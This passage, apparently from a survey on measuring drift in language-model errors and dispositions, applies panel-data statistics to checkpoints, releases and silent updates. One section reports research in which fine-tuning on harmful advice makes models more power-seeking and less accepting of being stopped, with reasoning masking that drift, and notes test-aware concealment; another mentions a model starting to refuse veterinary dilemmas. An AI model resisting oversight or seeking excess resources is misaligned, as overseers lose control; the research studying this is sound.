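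The correct estimate for the effect of length is zero. According to their formulas, an analysis without question constants would give 0.50. With constants, the estimate rises from 0.16 over five checkpoints to 0.41 over 50, because the constants remove less of the confusion in a longer panel.

An alternative is *first-differencing*, which relates the change in errors since the previous checkpoint to the change in length. In the example, it gives 0.09 for any number of checkpoints. It does better than question constants when the hidden trait is more persistent than the rest of the predictor, and worse when the trait is less persistent. Millimet and Bellemare also propose a rolling version, which combines separate estimates from each pair of neighbouring periods. This would suit checkpoints because the separate estimates could show whether the effect changes during training. Their main advice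 is to report several estimators, because disagreement between them is a sign that the assumptions are wrong.

First-differencing removes everything that two neighbouring checkpoints share, including any stable disposition to make an error. It can therefore help explain why errors appear and disappear, but it can't show which ones persist.

### How far firms drift

Economists have measured this kind of drift in wages. In *Do Firm Effects Drift?*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2020) used hourly wage records from Washington State for 2002 to 2014 to study how long differences in firms' pay last. They gave each firm a separate constant for every year but kept a single constant for each worker. They then applied the leave-out correction for noise to the variances and autocovariances of the firm constants.

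Among firms observed in every year, the 2002 constants had a variance of 0.0446. Their covariance with the 2005 constants was 0.0378, the same as with the 2014 constants, so nearly all the fading happened in the first three years.

This looks like the floor in the earlier example, but the variance of the constants also grew by about 30%, to 0.0586 in 2014. The permanent-transitory model with unchanging variances wouldn't produce that growth. Firms evidently acquired new lasting differences, so the correlation with 2002 kept falling, from 0.90 in 2005 to 0.74 in 2014, while the covariance held steady. Both measures are useful for studying checkpoints, because a falling correlation doesn't necessarily mean the original differences are fading.

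Lachowska and colleagues also describe the correlations with a simpler process that has no permanent part and retains about 98% of a firm's effect each year. At that rate, the effect would take roughly 30 years to halve, so 13 years of data can't easily distinguish slow fading from permanence.

The correction for noise matters because noise looks like drift. Letting the constants vary by year raised the share of wage variance due to firms from 11.7% to 14.0% without the correction, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% with it.

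To apply this to checkpoints, a researcher would estimate each question's error rate at every checkpoint from at least two runs, then calculate the covariance between each pair of checkpoints. If the runs are independent, noise doesn't bias these covariances, and only the variances need correcting. Without that correction, the correlations would be too low and the errors would look less persistent than they are.

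Pay at new firms drifted much more than at others. For firms that first appeared in 2003, the correlation between pay in that year and in 2014 was 0.46, compared with 0.79 for firms present throughout, and their pay took five or six years to stabilize. Errors at early checkpoints may drift in the same way. If so, a weak correlation between the first and last checkpoints would show little about how stable a model's errors are later in training.

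### Average scores across seeds and checkpoints

Researchers know most about whether average scores persist. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models. With the five original runs, this gives ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. The models are tiny by current standards, but few other public collections have both many seeds and many checkpoints. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was grouped, so the collection can't show which matters more.

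At each model size, accuracy on tests such as school science questions was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten training runs at the largest size. Those two had sudden jumps in prediction error during training and finished with unusually low scores. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs well before their scores fell, but reliably forecasting final scores from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

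Ten seeds help separate such accidents from the effects of training time. At every size except the largest, accuracy dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This drop appeared across seeds, so it is an effect of training at those sizes, whereas the collapse of the two large models was specific to them.

The models also developed at least one bias at a similar point in training, when they abruptly began to favour male words over female ones between steps 100 and 1,000. Scores on the gender tests varied a good deal between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small, unreliable tests more than real differences between the models.

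Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the training text, so the two effects could be measured separately. For each benchmark, the researchers averaged each model's scores over its last checkpoints and measured how much these averages varied between models. They compared this variation with *checkpoint noise*, how much a single model's score varies between its last checkpoints.

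Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between text orders (R² = 0.86). R² is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other explains. Checkpoint noise at the end of training was also closely related to how much scores moved over the whole run (R² = 0.95). Because final checkpoints take little extra compute and new training runs take a lot, Heineman and colleagues recommend using checkpoint noise as a stand-in for the other kinds of variation.

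That is reasonable for their purpose of finding which benchmarks give reliable results, but R² would be 1 even if changing the seed always caused twice as much variation as moving between checkpoints. The two kinds of variation also differ in how long they last. Movement between nearby checkpoints comes from the fading part and fresh noise, while a difference between seeds that remains after averaging many checkpoints is mostly lasting. Checkpoint noise therefore can't show whether a second training run would have the same weaknesses.

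A single checkpoint's score may mean little. On a test of harder science questions, one model's accuracy varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across its final 30 checkpoints. In another experiment, Heineman and colleagues used very small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Judging models by their average score on 30 benchmarks, they were right for 68.9% of the pairs when they used only final checkpoints and 71.3% when they averaged scores over several checkpoints.

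Larger benchmarks didn't always have less checkpoint noise. A benchmark with over 30,000 machine-written questions had more noise than a set of 300 school science questions. If training changed the answer to each question independently, the changes would almost cancel out over 30,000 questions. Changes in the weights therefore probably shift the answers to many questions in the same direction.

### Answers to individual questions

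*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of two models that both have an accuracy of 60% but overlap on only 20% of their individual predictions, a difference that can't be seen from average accuracy alone.

van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between models' answers with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If four options are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means that the models choose the same option on 62.5% of the questions.

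On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Agreement between a checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the same training run reached about 0.5 around step 1,000, levelled off until step 10,000 and then rose. So after step 10,000, each model's answers moved closer to its own final answers but no closer to those of the other seeds. Part of a model's final pattern of answers is evidently specific to its training run.

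Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models begin by choosing the same wrong default answers. Such errors would appear across seeds but would not persist through training.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities models assign to the next token. Models with different seeds first converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster and the smaller ones never did, so small model size may partly explain why agreement in the Pythia answers was only 0.5. Convergence was also less reliable for rare words and content words than for common words and function words such as "the". Factual mistakes usually involve content words, so they may depend on the seed more than the average prediction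 does.

The late rise in agreement with the final checkpoint is weaker evidence of settled answers than it seems, because checkpoints whose weights barely differ will mostly give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations moved most between checkpoints around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and that this movement then declined roughly in line with the learning rate.

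The test software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so these answers contain no run noise. But a tiny change in the weights can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied. Comparing the probabilities as well as the chosen options would show which flips reflect a substantial change.

Kappa also counts agreement on correct answers, so it doesn't measure how many errors persist. If two models each get 60% of the questions right and choose the same option on 62.5%, they might fail exactly the same 40% but usually choose different wrong options. Or they might both fail only 22.5% of the questions and nearly always choose the same wrong option on those, in which case each model fails only 56% of the questions the other fails.

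No published study appears to have estimated how much of a model's error on particular questions lasts through training, after correcting for noise. The material for such a study may already exist. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints, which anyone can retest, and Heineman and colleagues released evaluation results covering 200 million test instances.

### Directions inside the model

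As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *persona vector* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four persona vectors through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

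At each checkpoint, the researchers had the model continue passages about a character named Alex. Some passages described Alex as having the trait and others its opposite. Another language model checked that the continuations made sense and showed the intended character. They then subtracted the average activations for one kind of continuation from those for the other. To test the resulting vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model was writing and measured how much more strongly the text showed the trait.

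Usable vectors first appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the finished chat model, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists while training refines it.

The evidence for a *single* lasting direction is weaker. At the earliest usable checkpoint, the vector's cosine with the final vector was only about 0.3, an angle of over 70 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly always close to right angles, with a cosine near 0, so the early vector has something in common with the final one, but most of it points in other directions.

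The success of an early vector on a later model also doesn't show that the direction stayed the same, because quite different directions can have the same effect. At the final checkpoint, the researchers extracted the evil vector in three ways: from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but all of them made the model's writing more evil.

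Noise may also have lowered the cosines for early checkpoints, which produce fewer usable continuations to average. To measure how much of the apparent drift is noise, one could split each checkpoint's continuations in half and compare the average vectors of the two halves.

The results partly carried over to Apertus-8B, another open model. Its early vectors for rudeness and sycophancy mostly still worked on the finished chat model, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect.

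Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed one training run of each model, so they can't separate the effects of training time from the peculiarities of that run. Adding seeds would complicate the comparison, because two runs can represent the same trait in different coordinates, and the cosine between their vectors would then mean little. Some work on small models has begun to compare internal structure across seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) mentions a comparison of trait vectors among nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, through all 154 checkpoints of nine 14-million-parameter models.

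A direction can persist without causing any errors. Continuations from the final OLMo-3 checkpoint averaged about 1.5 out of 100 for evil before the researchers added the evil vector.

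## Following errors across releases, fine-tuning and silent updates

Most users see only releases, not checkpoints. Developers replace releases every few months, businesses *fine-tune* them (train them further on their own examples), and providers can alter the software that runs a model without changing its name. Researchers testing whether a disposition survives such a change often have only two versions to compare, so they first need to know how much two sets of results from an unchanged model would differ.

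### How much an unchanged model seems to change

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method modelled on how laboratories check a scale. It uses paired comparisons, in which both versions of a model answer the same questions. A *null test* applies the same procedure to two samples of answers from one unchanged model. The true difference is then zero, so any observed difference is noise. About 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow and researchers will mistake noise for drift.

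The *smallest detectable change* is the true change that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting. It equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference. A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, but because of noise, a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant result only half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises that chance to 80%. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

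By this standard, many published comparisons are too small. Reported rates of misaligned answers in fine-tuned open models are often below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the number needed is higher.

### One point better, 190 answers reversed

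When a model answers 1,000 questions once before an update and once after it, many individual answers can change even if the change in the average score is too small to detect.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 700 | 90 | 790 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, while 190 answers switch between correct and incorrect. The standard error of the paired difference is 1.4 percentage points, so the smallest detectable change is 3.9 points and the gain could easily be noise.

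Some of those would have reversed anyway. To find out how many, the researcher can run each version twice. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 120 questions, and so do two runs of the new one. The excess disagreement between versions then measures how much the model has changed:

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates on a question before and after the update. Here the result is 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07. If 40 questions had gone from always wrong to always right and 30 had gone the other way, that would produce exactly this excess and the one-point gain. Smaller changes on more questions could also produce both.

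*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small open models using ten runs of each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but Cacioli counted 254 questions on which it was reliably worse, along with 306 on which it was reliably better. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law.

The threshold for "reliably" was too low for some questions. Cacioli used one estimate of noise for all of them, and many had no noise at all, which lowered the estimate so much that a difference of two answers in ten counted as reliable. On a question that an unchanged model fails half the time, two sets of ten runs would differ by at least that much about half the time. But the median change was nine answers in ten, so noise can't explain most of the reversals.

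Comparing one answer from each version is a poor substitute for repeated runs. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, single answers at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 had not changed reliably over ten runs. They missed 179 of the 425 questions that had. (These figures are approximate, since they depend on the same threshold and the paper gives conflicting totals for the Llama pair.)

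### Predicting which right answers will turn wrong

The 90 questions in the table that went from right to wrong are the most likely to trouble existing users. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict such questions for six updates of small open models, using six sets of multiple-choice, mathematics and programming problems.

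On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide to which questions had gone from right to wrong. When one such question was paired with one that had stayed right, the new model was less confident about the first in 82% to 85% of pairs for the five main updates, compared with 50% by chance. But these pairs included only questions the old model got right, which a user can't identify without an answer key. When all questions were included, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

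Measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and on code, but no signal was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe (by 1.8 points), because it also undid some of the new model's improvements.

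On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence in an answer was a good predictor of failure after the update, so many of the lost answers were probably ones it had barely got right. On HumanEval, confidence predicted little. Each version gave only one answer per question, at temperature zero, so the count of lost answers includes near-ties as well as questions where the model changed substantially.

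### Fine-tuning on rising shares of harmful advice

To test whether the method could detect drift with a known cause, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on bad medical advice. One was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions, and the share with subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all.

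Kaplan then tested the models on three sets of questions:

- 30 on self-interest, which ask whether the model would take resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs
- 30 on oversight, which ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified
- 35 clearly harmful requests, which it should refuse

Each question in the first two sets came in six paraphrases, which Kaplan treated as one cluster when calculating uncertainty. Treating them as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

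A separate language model classified the replies as aligned or not, with hedged replies counting as not aligned. The main comparison was with a copy of the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, since any fine-tuning can have side effects. Fine-tuning Llama on correct advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

For the null test, every model answered every prompt twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The smallest detectable change on these questions was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For the harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points.

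The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

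With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set. At 75%, the study could rule out a change of more than about 3 points. But when Kaplan switched off reasoning in the model trained at 75%, its rate of aligned answers was 30 points lower. On medical questions outside the training set, the same model gave harmful advice 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

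A ceiling effect explains only part of the gap. The comparison copy was already aligned 97% of the time with reasoning on. But if reasoning added a fixed amount to the log-odds of an aligned answer, the 75% copy would have dropped by about 12 points, and it dropped by only 1.

### What the reasoning was doing

At 75% harmful advice, only 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was finished, reduced the self-interest drift from 21 points to 5. In a separate test, meaningless filler of the same length seemed to reduce the drift from 23 points to 15, though that result is less certain.

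Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to a selfish plan and then concealed it. Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that the model's original safety training regains influence when the model reasons before answering. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan hasn't done this.

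Kaplan also measured the models' activations along directions associated with traits, a method related to the persona vectors discussed earlier. At 75% harmful advice, Qwen's activations had moved 71% as far in the power-seeking direction as they did at 100%, which matches its behavior with reasoning off. However, fine-tuning on correct advice had already moved them about twice as far as the further shift caused by harmful content, without making the answers less aligned. So movement in that direction shows that the model changed, but not that it became more power-seeking.

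Kaplan describes the reasoning as hiding a learned disposition. But if a disposition is a tendency under stated conditions, the 75% copy has a strong tendency towards self-interested answers when it responds directly and almost none when it reasons first. A description of the model needs to include both, and a result is incomplete without the reasoning setting. Businesses often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, and a safety test with reasoning on provides little evidence about how a model behaves without it.

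An overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the combined rate of aligned answers by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight sets because of that run, then wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, self-interest worsened by only 12 points. Regression to the mean would predict some shrinkage.

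The study has several weaknesses. Both models are small, and for most shares of harmful advice in the training data, there is only one fine-tuned copy. The unmodified Qwen's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which the null test doesn't capture because each pair of samples came from the same server. In the main tests with reasoning on, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, but a later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning may show more drift. The questions were easy to recognize as tests. Answers to the most test-like questions didn't drift less, but this doesn't rule out a model hiding its behavior on purpose. Since Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, the results don't show how often ordinary updates cause it.

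### From one release to the next

Scores can also change a lot between ordinary releases. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all open models with at most 12 billion parameters. It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safety, and asked each question with three prompts. This gave 40 comparisons between consecutive generations.

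The average absolute change was 8.00 percentage points. Noise alone would put this figure above zero, so Fan and colleagues simulated scores assuming that every generation of a model had the same success rate. The average absolute change in the simulations was 2.22 points.

They warn that this is a reference figure, not a proper paired test. The simulation treated every answer as independent, but the real models all answered the same questions, and each question appeared three times. Reusing the questions makes the real noise smaller than in the simulation, while correlation between the prompts makes it larger. The models also ran at temperature zero, so rerunning an unchanged model would have given nearly the same score. Because Fan and colleagues didn't keep the answers to individual questions, nobody can use their data to build a two-by-two table showing how many answers reversed.

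Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were for the worse. Qwen2.5 scored lower than Qwen2 on all five benchmarks, and its truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. This drop may not mean Qwen2.5 was less truthful, because one of the three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but the researchers cut off every reply at 64 tokens, which could penalize a model that gives longer explanations. Four of the five benchmarks were also non-standard versions. The audit is a good reason to retest each new release, but it is weak evidence about how the models' dispositions changed.

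Some tendencies carry over from one release to the next. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup, and how much, changing only the founder's name, pronouns and university. In all 16 tests, which included four older models and their successors, the models invested more on average when the founder had attended an elite university.

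The size of this preference depends on how it is measured. Facchini mainly measured it as the gap between elite and other founders, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. For Mistral's models, this figure rose from 0.23 to 0.51 between the older release and its successor. The gap itself fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, which could be noise, while the standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000. The preference therefore looked stronger mainly because the newer model's decisions varied less.

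The same preference can also show up in a different decision in a new release. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With its successor, this gap fell to €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Tracking only the amounts given to funded founders would have made the preference appear to be fading.

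### When the name stays the same

Providers can change how a model behaves without announcing a new release. In August 2026, Huang repeated part of the study of yes-or-no answers on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using matched questions from June. With reasoning off, the effect of option order had roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, was −0.273 both times, so a study that measured only this effect would have found no drift.

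At the low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. It had also begun to refuse to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

For comparison, when Huang repeated identical prompts on Claude models two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers matched. The order effect was estimated from only 11 groups of matched questions, but larger comparisons showed similar falls. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model name don't change, but the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the answers can change. Huang's data can't show which of these was responsible.

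The researcher's own software could also cause a difference between rounds. Huang found that the standard command-line program for Claude adds a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering to whatever the user types. Both rounds of the Sonnet comparison used the same stripped-down setup, and its added text changed only in dates and version numbers, so the software is unlikely to explain the difference.

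In another case, the access route is a more likely cause of the changed results than a silent update. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, had an agent adapt its answering strategy to the preferences of GPT-4o, which judged its answers, and measured how much the strategies learned on one type of task affected those learned on another. In May 2026 the effect was strong in all eight repetitions, averaging 1.18. In June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o, it was exactly zero in all eight. Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

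But both batches had reached GPT-4o through an intermediary service called api2d. When Liu used a different service on June 27, the strong effect returned, averaging 1.25 in five repetitions. The exact zeros are also suspicious because the agent chose its strategies partly at random, so even a judge with no preferences should have produced small differences. Liu had also discarded another all-zero GPT-4o result as a data artifact. OpenAI could have made an update and later reversed it, but a fault in the service or in the code that read its replies is a simpler explanation.

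The best comparison over a long period is Facchini's test of GPT-4.1. Facchini used identical prompts and the same dated model name in September 2025 and September 2026, collecting 5,400 answers each time, then repeated the test five weeks after the second round to measure short-term variation. The standardized preference for elite universities was 0.47 in the first test, 0.37 a year later and 0.38 five weeks after that. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero, then rose to 0.07.

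Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more over the year than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect clearly changed once the analysis allowed for having only 36 founder names and for testing nine effects. The software also didn't record which model had replied in 2025. So the pattern of preferences under that model name probably changed, but the results don't reliably show which preferences did.

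The five-week repeat is a more demanding null test than running the model twice in one afternoon because it includes the ordinary variation in a provider's service, but its results apply only to that model. Over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the change was still present in the strict analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September test, so Facchini regards the fall as instability rather than drift.

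A null test should also include every source of noise present in the real comparison. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. One more day of news could hardly have changed the ratings of actions taken months earlier. The likely reason is that the order of the items stayed the same within a day but changed the next day, so same-day reruns understated the noise.

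Finally, the scorer can change while the model stays the same. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots mostly cancel out when the same judge scores both versions, but that requires the judge to stay the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge rescored answers on a later day, and the share it labeled as biased fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one group and rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in another. The likely cause was the program that sent it the answers, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens to each request. The researchers locked the program's version. Where a comparison spanned the update, they had the judge rescore answers from before and after it on the same day, which was possible only because they had kept the original answers.

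## When one error causes the next

An agent can make five errors in a row because the task is hard for it, or because the first error caused the other four. Correcting the first error might prevent the other four if it caused them, but not if the task is hard for the agent. The *transcript*, the full record of a conversation or task, can look the same in both cases.

Economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, and Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes two explanations. One is heterogeneity, meaning that these people differ from others in some lasting way that nobody has measured. The other is state dependence, meaning that unemployment itself harms their prospects, perhaps because they miss out on work experience. A temporary programme that keeps people in work will still help them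 years later if unemployment causes more unemployment, but the benefit will end with the programme if people simply differ.

### Four urns

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Suppose each transcript has its own urn, the agent draws a ball at every step and puts it back, and a red ball means an error.

- **Identical urns.** Every urn has the same contents, which never change. An error doesn't help predict the next one.
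- **Different urns.** Some urns have more red balls than others, but the contents never change. An error suggests that the urn has many red balls, so another error is likelier. This is heterogeneity.
- **Urns that gain red balls.** The urns start out identical, but drawing a red ball adds more red ones. This is state dependence.
- **Drifting urns.** The urns start out identical, and after every draw someone swaps some of the balls at random, whatever the colour drawn. Errors cluster because the contents change gradually. An agent that passes through easy and hard stretches of a task would behave like this.

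An error predicts another error in every case except the one with identical urns, but it causes another only when drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. Counting the errors in each transcript isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, who studied accident-prone people in 1951, with showing that distinguishing them requires a history of events for each person.

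In Heckman's data on married women, previous employment made current employment more likely for women past their childbearing years, even after accounting for other differences between them. The effect was weak for younger women. Estimates that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect of previous work. The unmeasured differences also faded over time, as they would with drifting urns.

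### Why the obvious regressions fail

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, it makes errors on 10% of steps in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones, and no error affects any other. Over all tasks, the error rate is 43% after an error and 24% after a correct step, because most errors come from hard tasks. Regressing each result on the previous one would give an estimate that an error raises the chance of another by 19 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. This 0.19 is the intraclass correlation, with transcripts as the units.

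Heckman's remedy is to give each person, or here each transcript, a separate constant. This works when the histories are long, but in short ones it creates a bias in the opposite direction, because the constant is estimated from the same few results that the regression is meant to explain. If a transcript has two errors in four turns and one of them was on the previous turn, only one is left for the other three turns. An error therefore seems to make the next one less likely.

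This is *Nickell bias*, which the economist Stephen Nickell worked out in 1981. When errors are independent, the estimated effect averages about −1/(n − 1) in a large set of transcripts with n turns each. That is −0.33 for four turns and −0.01 for 100. In the example with easy and hard tasks, four turns would give an estimate of +0.19 without the constants and −0.33 with them. The bias can also reverse the sign of a real effect. If an error raised the chance of another by 30 percentage points and the overall error rate was steady, the estimate from four turns would be about −15 points.

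Random effects don't solve the problem. Allison (2015) warns in *Don't Put Lagged Dependent Variables in Mixed Models* that including the previous outcome in a random-effects model usually leads to severe bias. Such a model assumes that the constants are unrelated to the predictors, but the previous outcome is a predictor that depends on the constant.

The first turn is a particular problem because no earlier turn can explain it. In the example, 83% of the transcripts that begin with an error come from hard tasks. If we assume the first result is unrelated to difficulty, we have to attribute the gap between 43% and 24% on the second turn to the first error. One remedy is to let the distribution of the constants depend on the first result. If the record starts partway through a task, earlier unrecorded errors may also have caused the first recorded error.

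### A test that needs four turns

A logistic model avoids these problems if we compare the right sequences. Let y be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct turn, and suppose that

log-odds of an error = a + γ × (previous result)

Here a is the tendency to make errors in this transcript, and γ is the effect of an error on the next turn. The conditional logit described earlier removes a, but its usual form doesn't work when the predictor is an earlier outcome, as Chamberlain notes in *Panel Data* (1984). His *Heterogeneity, omitted variable bias, and duration dependence* (1985) sets out the solution, which is to hold the first and last outcomes fixed as well.

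Take transcripts with four turns in which exactly one of the middle two is an error. The error can come on turn 3, giving the order (0,1), or on turn 2, giving (1,0). Write D for 1 + e^(a + γy₁). Given the first result, the probabilities of the other three are:

| Middle turns | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 1/D | e^a / (1 + e^a) | e^((a + γ)y₄) / (1 + e^(a + γ)) |
| (1,0) | e^(a + γy₁) / D | 1 / (1 + e^(a + γ)) | e^(ay₄) / (1 + e^a) |

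Multiplying along each row gives the probability of that sequence. Both rows have the same three denominators, so these cancel when we divide the first product by the second. The terms in a cancel too, leaving

odds of (0,1) against (1,0) = e^(γ(y₄ − y₁))

The transcript's own tendency toward errors has dropped out, so it doesn't matter whether the task was easy or hard. The test takes the first result as given, so it doesn't require a model of how that result arose.

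Suppose 60 transcripts have the sequence 0011 and 30 have 0101. Both sequences start with a correct turn and end with an error, so y₄ − y₁ = 1 and the odds of 0011 over 0101 are e^γ. These odds depend on γ because both sequences contain two errors, but only in 0011 does one directly follow the other. The estimated odds are 60/30 = 2, so γ = ln 2, or about 0.69, which means an error doubles the odds of an error on the next turn. The 95% interval for this odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.1.

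The test needs at least four turns. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (Honoré and Weidner, 2020) shows that three observations per unit are not enough to remove the constants in this way. The test also discards most of the data. If errors were independent and occurred on 5% of turns, only about one transcript in 220 would have either 0011 or 0101, so collecting 90 of them would take about 20,000 transcripts.

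### When the turns are not equally hard

The test assumes that *a* stays the same on turns 2, 3 and 4. If later turns are harder, errors will come late and 0011 will outnumber 0101 even if no error causes another. The other possible sequences help detect this. The table gives the expected odds of the later error against the earlier one in two cases. In the first, an error doubles the odds of another and all turns are equally hard. In the second, errors have no effect on later turns, but the odds of an error are twice as high on turns 3 and 4 as on turn 2.

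| Sequences compared | Errors cause errors | Later turns are harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 against 0101 | 2 | 2 |
| 1010 against 1100 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0010 against 0100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1011 against 1101 | 1 | 2 |

The two explanations predict the same first row but different second rows. Dividing the first row by the second gives e^(2γ), which is 4 if errors cause errors and 1 if they don't. This works however hard turn 2 is, as long as turns 3 and 4 are equally hard. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Honoré and Kyriazidou, 2000) uses the same idea when researchers have measured features of each period, such as question length, and compares only sequences in which these features match in the relevant periods.

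Requiring a match can leave very little data. Honoré and Weidner's equations allow the measured features to differ on every turn. If each transcript gets harder at its own steady rate, their method needs at least nine turns. Dobronyi, Ouyang and Yang (*Revisiting Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, 2023) allow any pattern of change over time, provided all transcripts share it. Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer (*Identification of Dynamic Binary Response Models*, 2021) also allow shared changes, but they make weaker assumptions and aim to find the set of values consistent with the data.

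Researchers who design an evaluation can more simply randomize the order of the questions for each transcript. If errors don't affect one another, every order of the same results is then equally likely, so 0011 should be as common as 0101. But randomizing doesn't remove the effect of the growing context, because turn 4 always comes after more text than turn 2.

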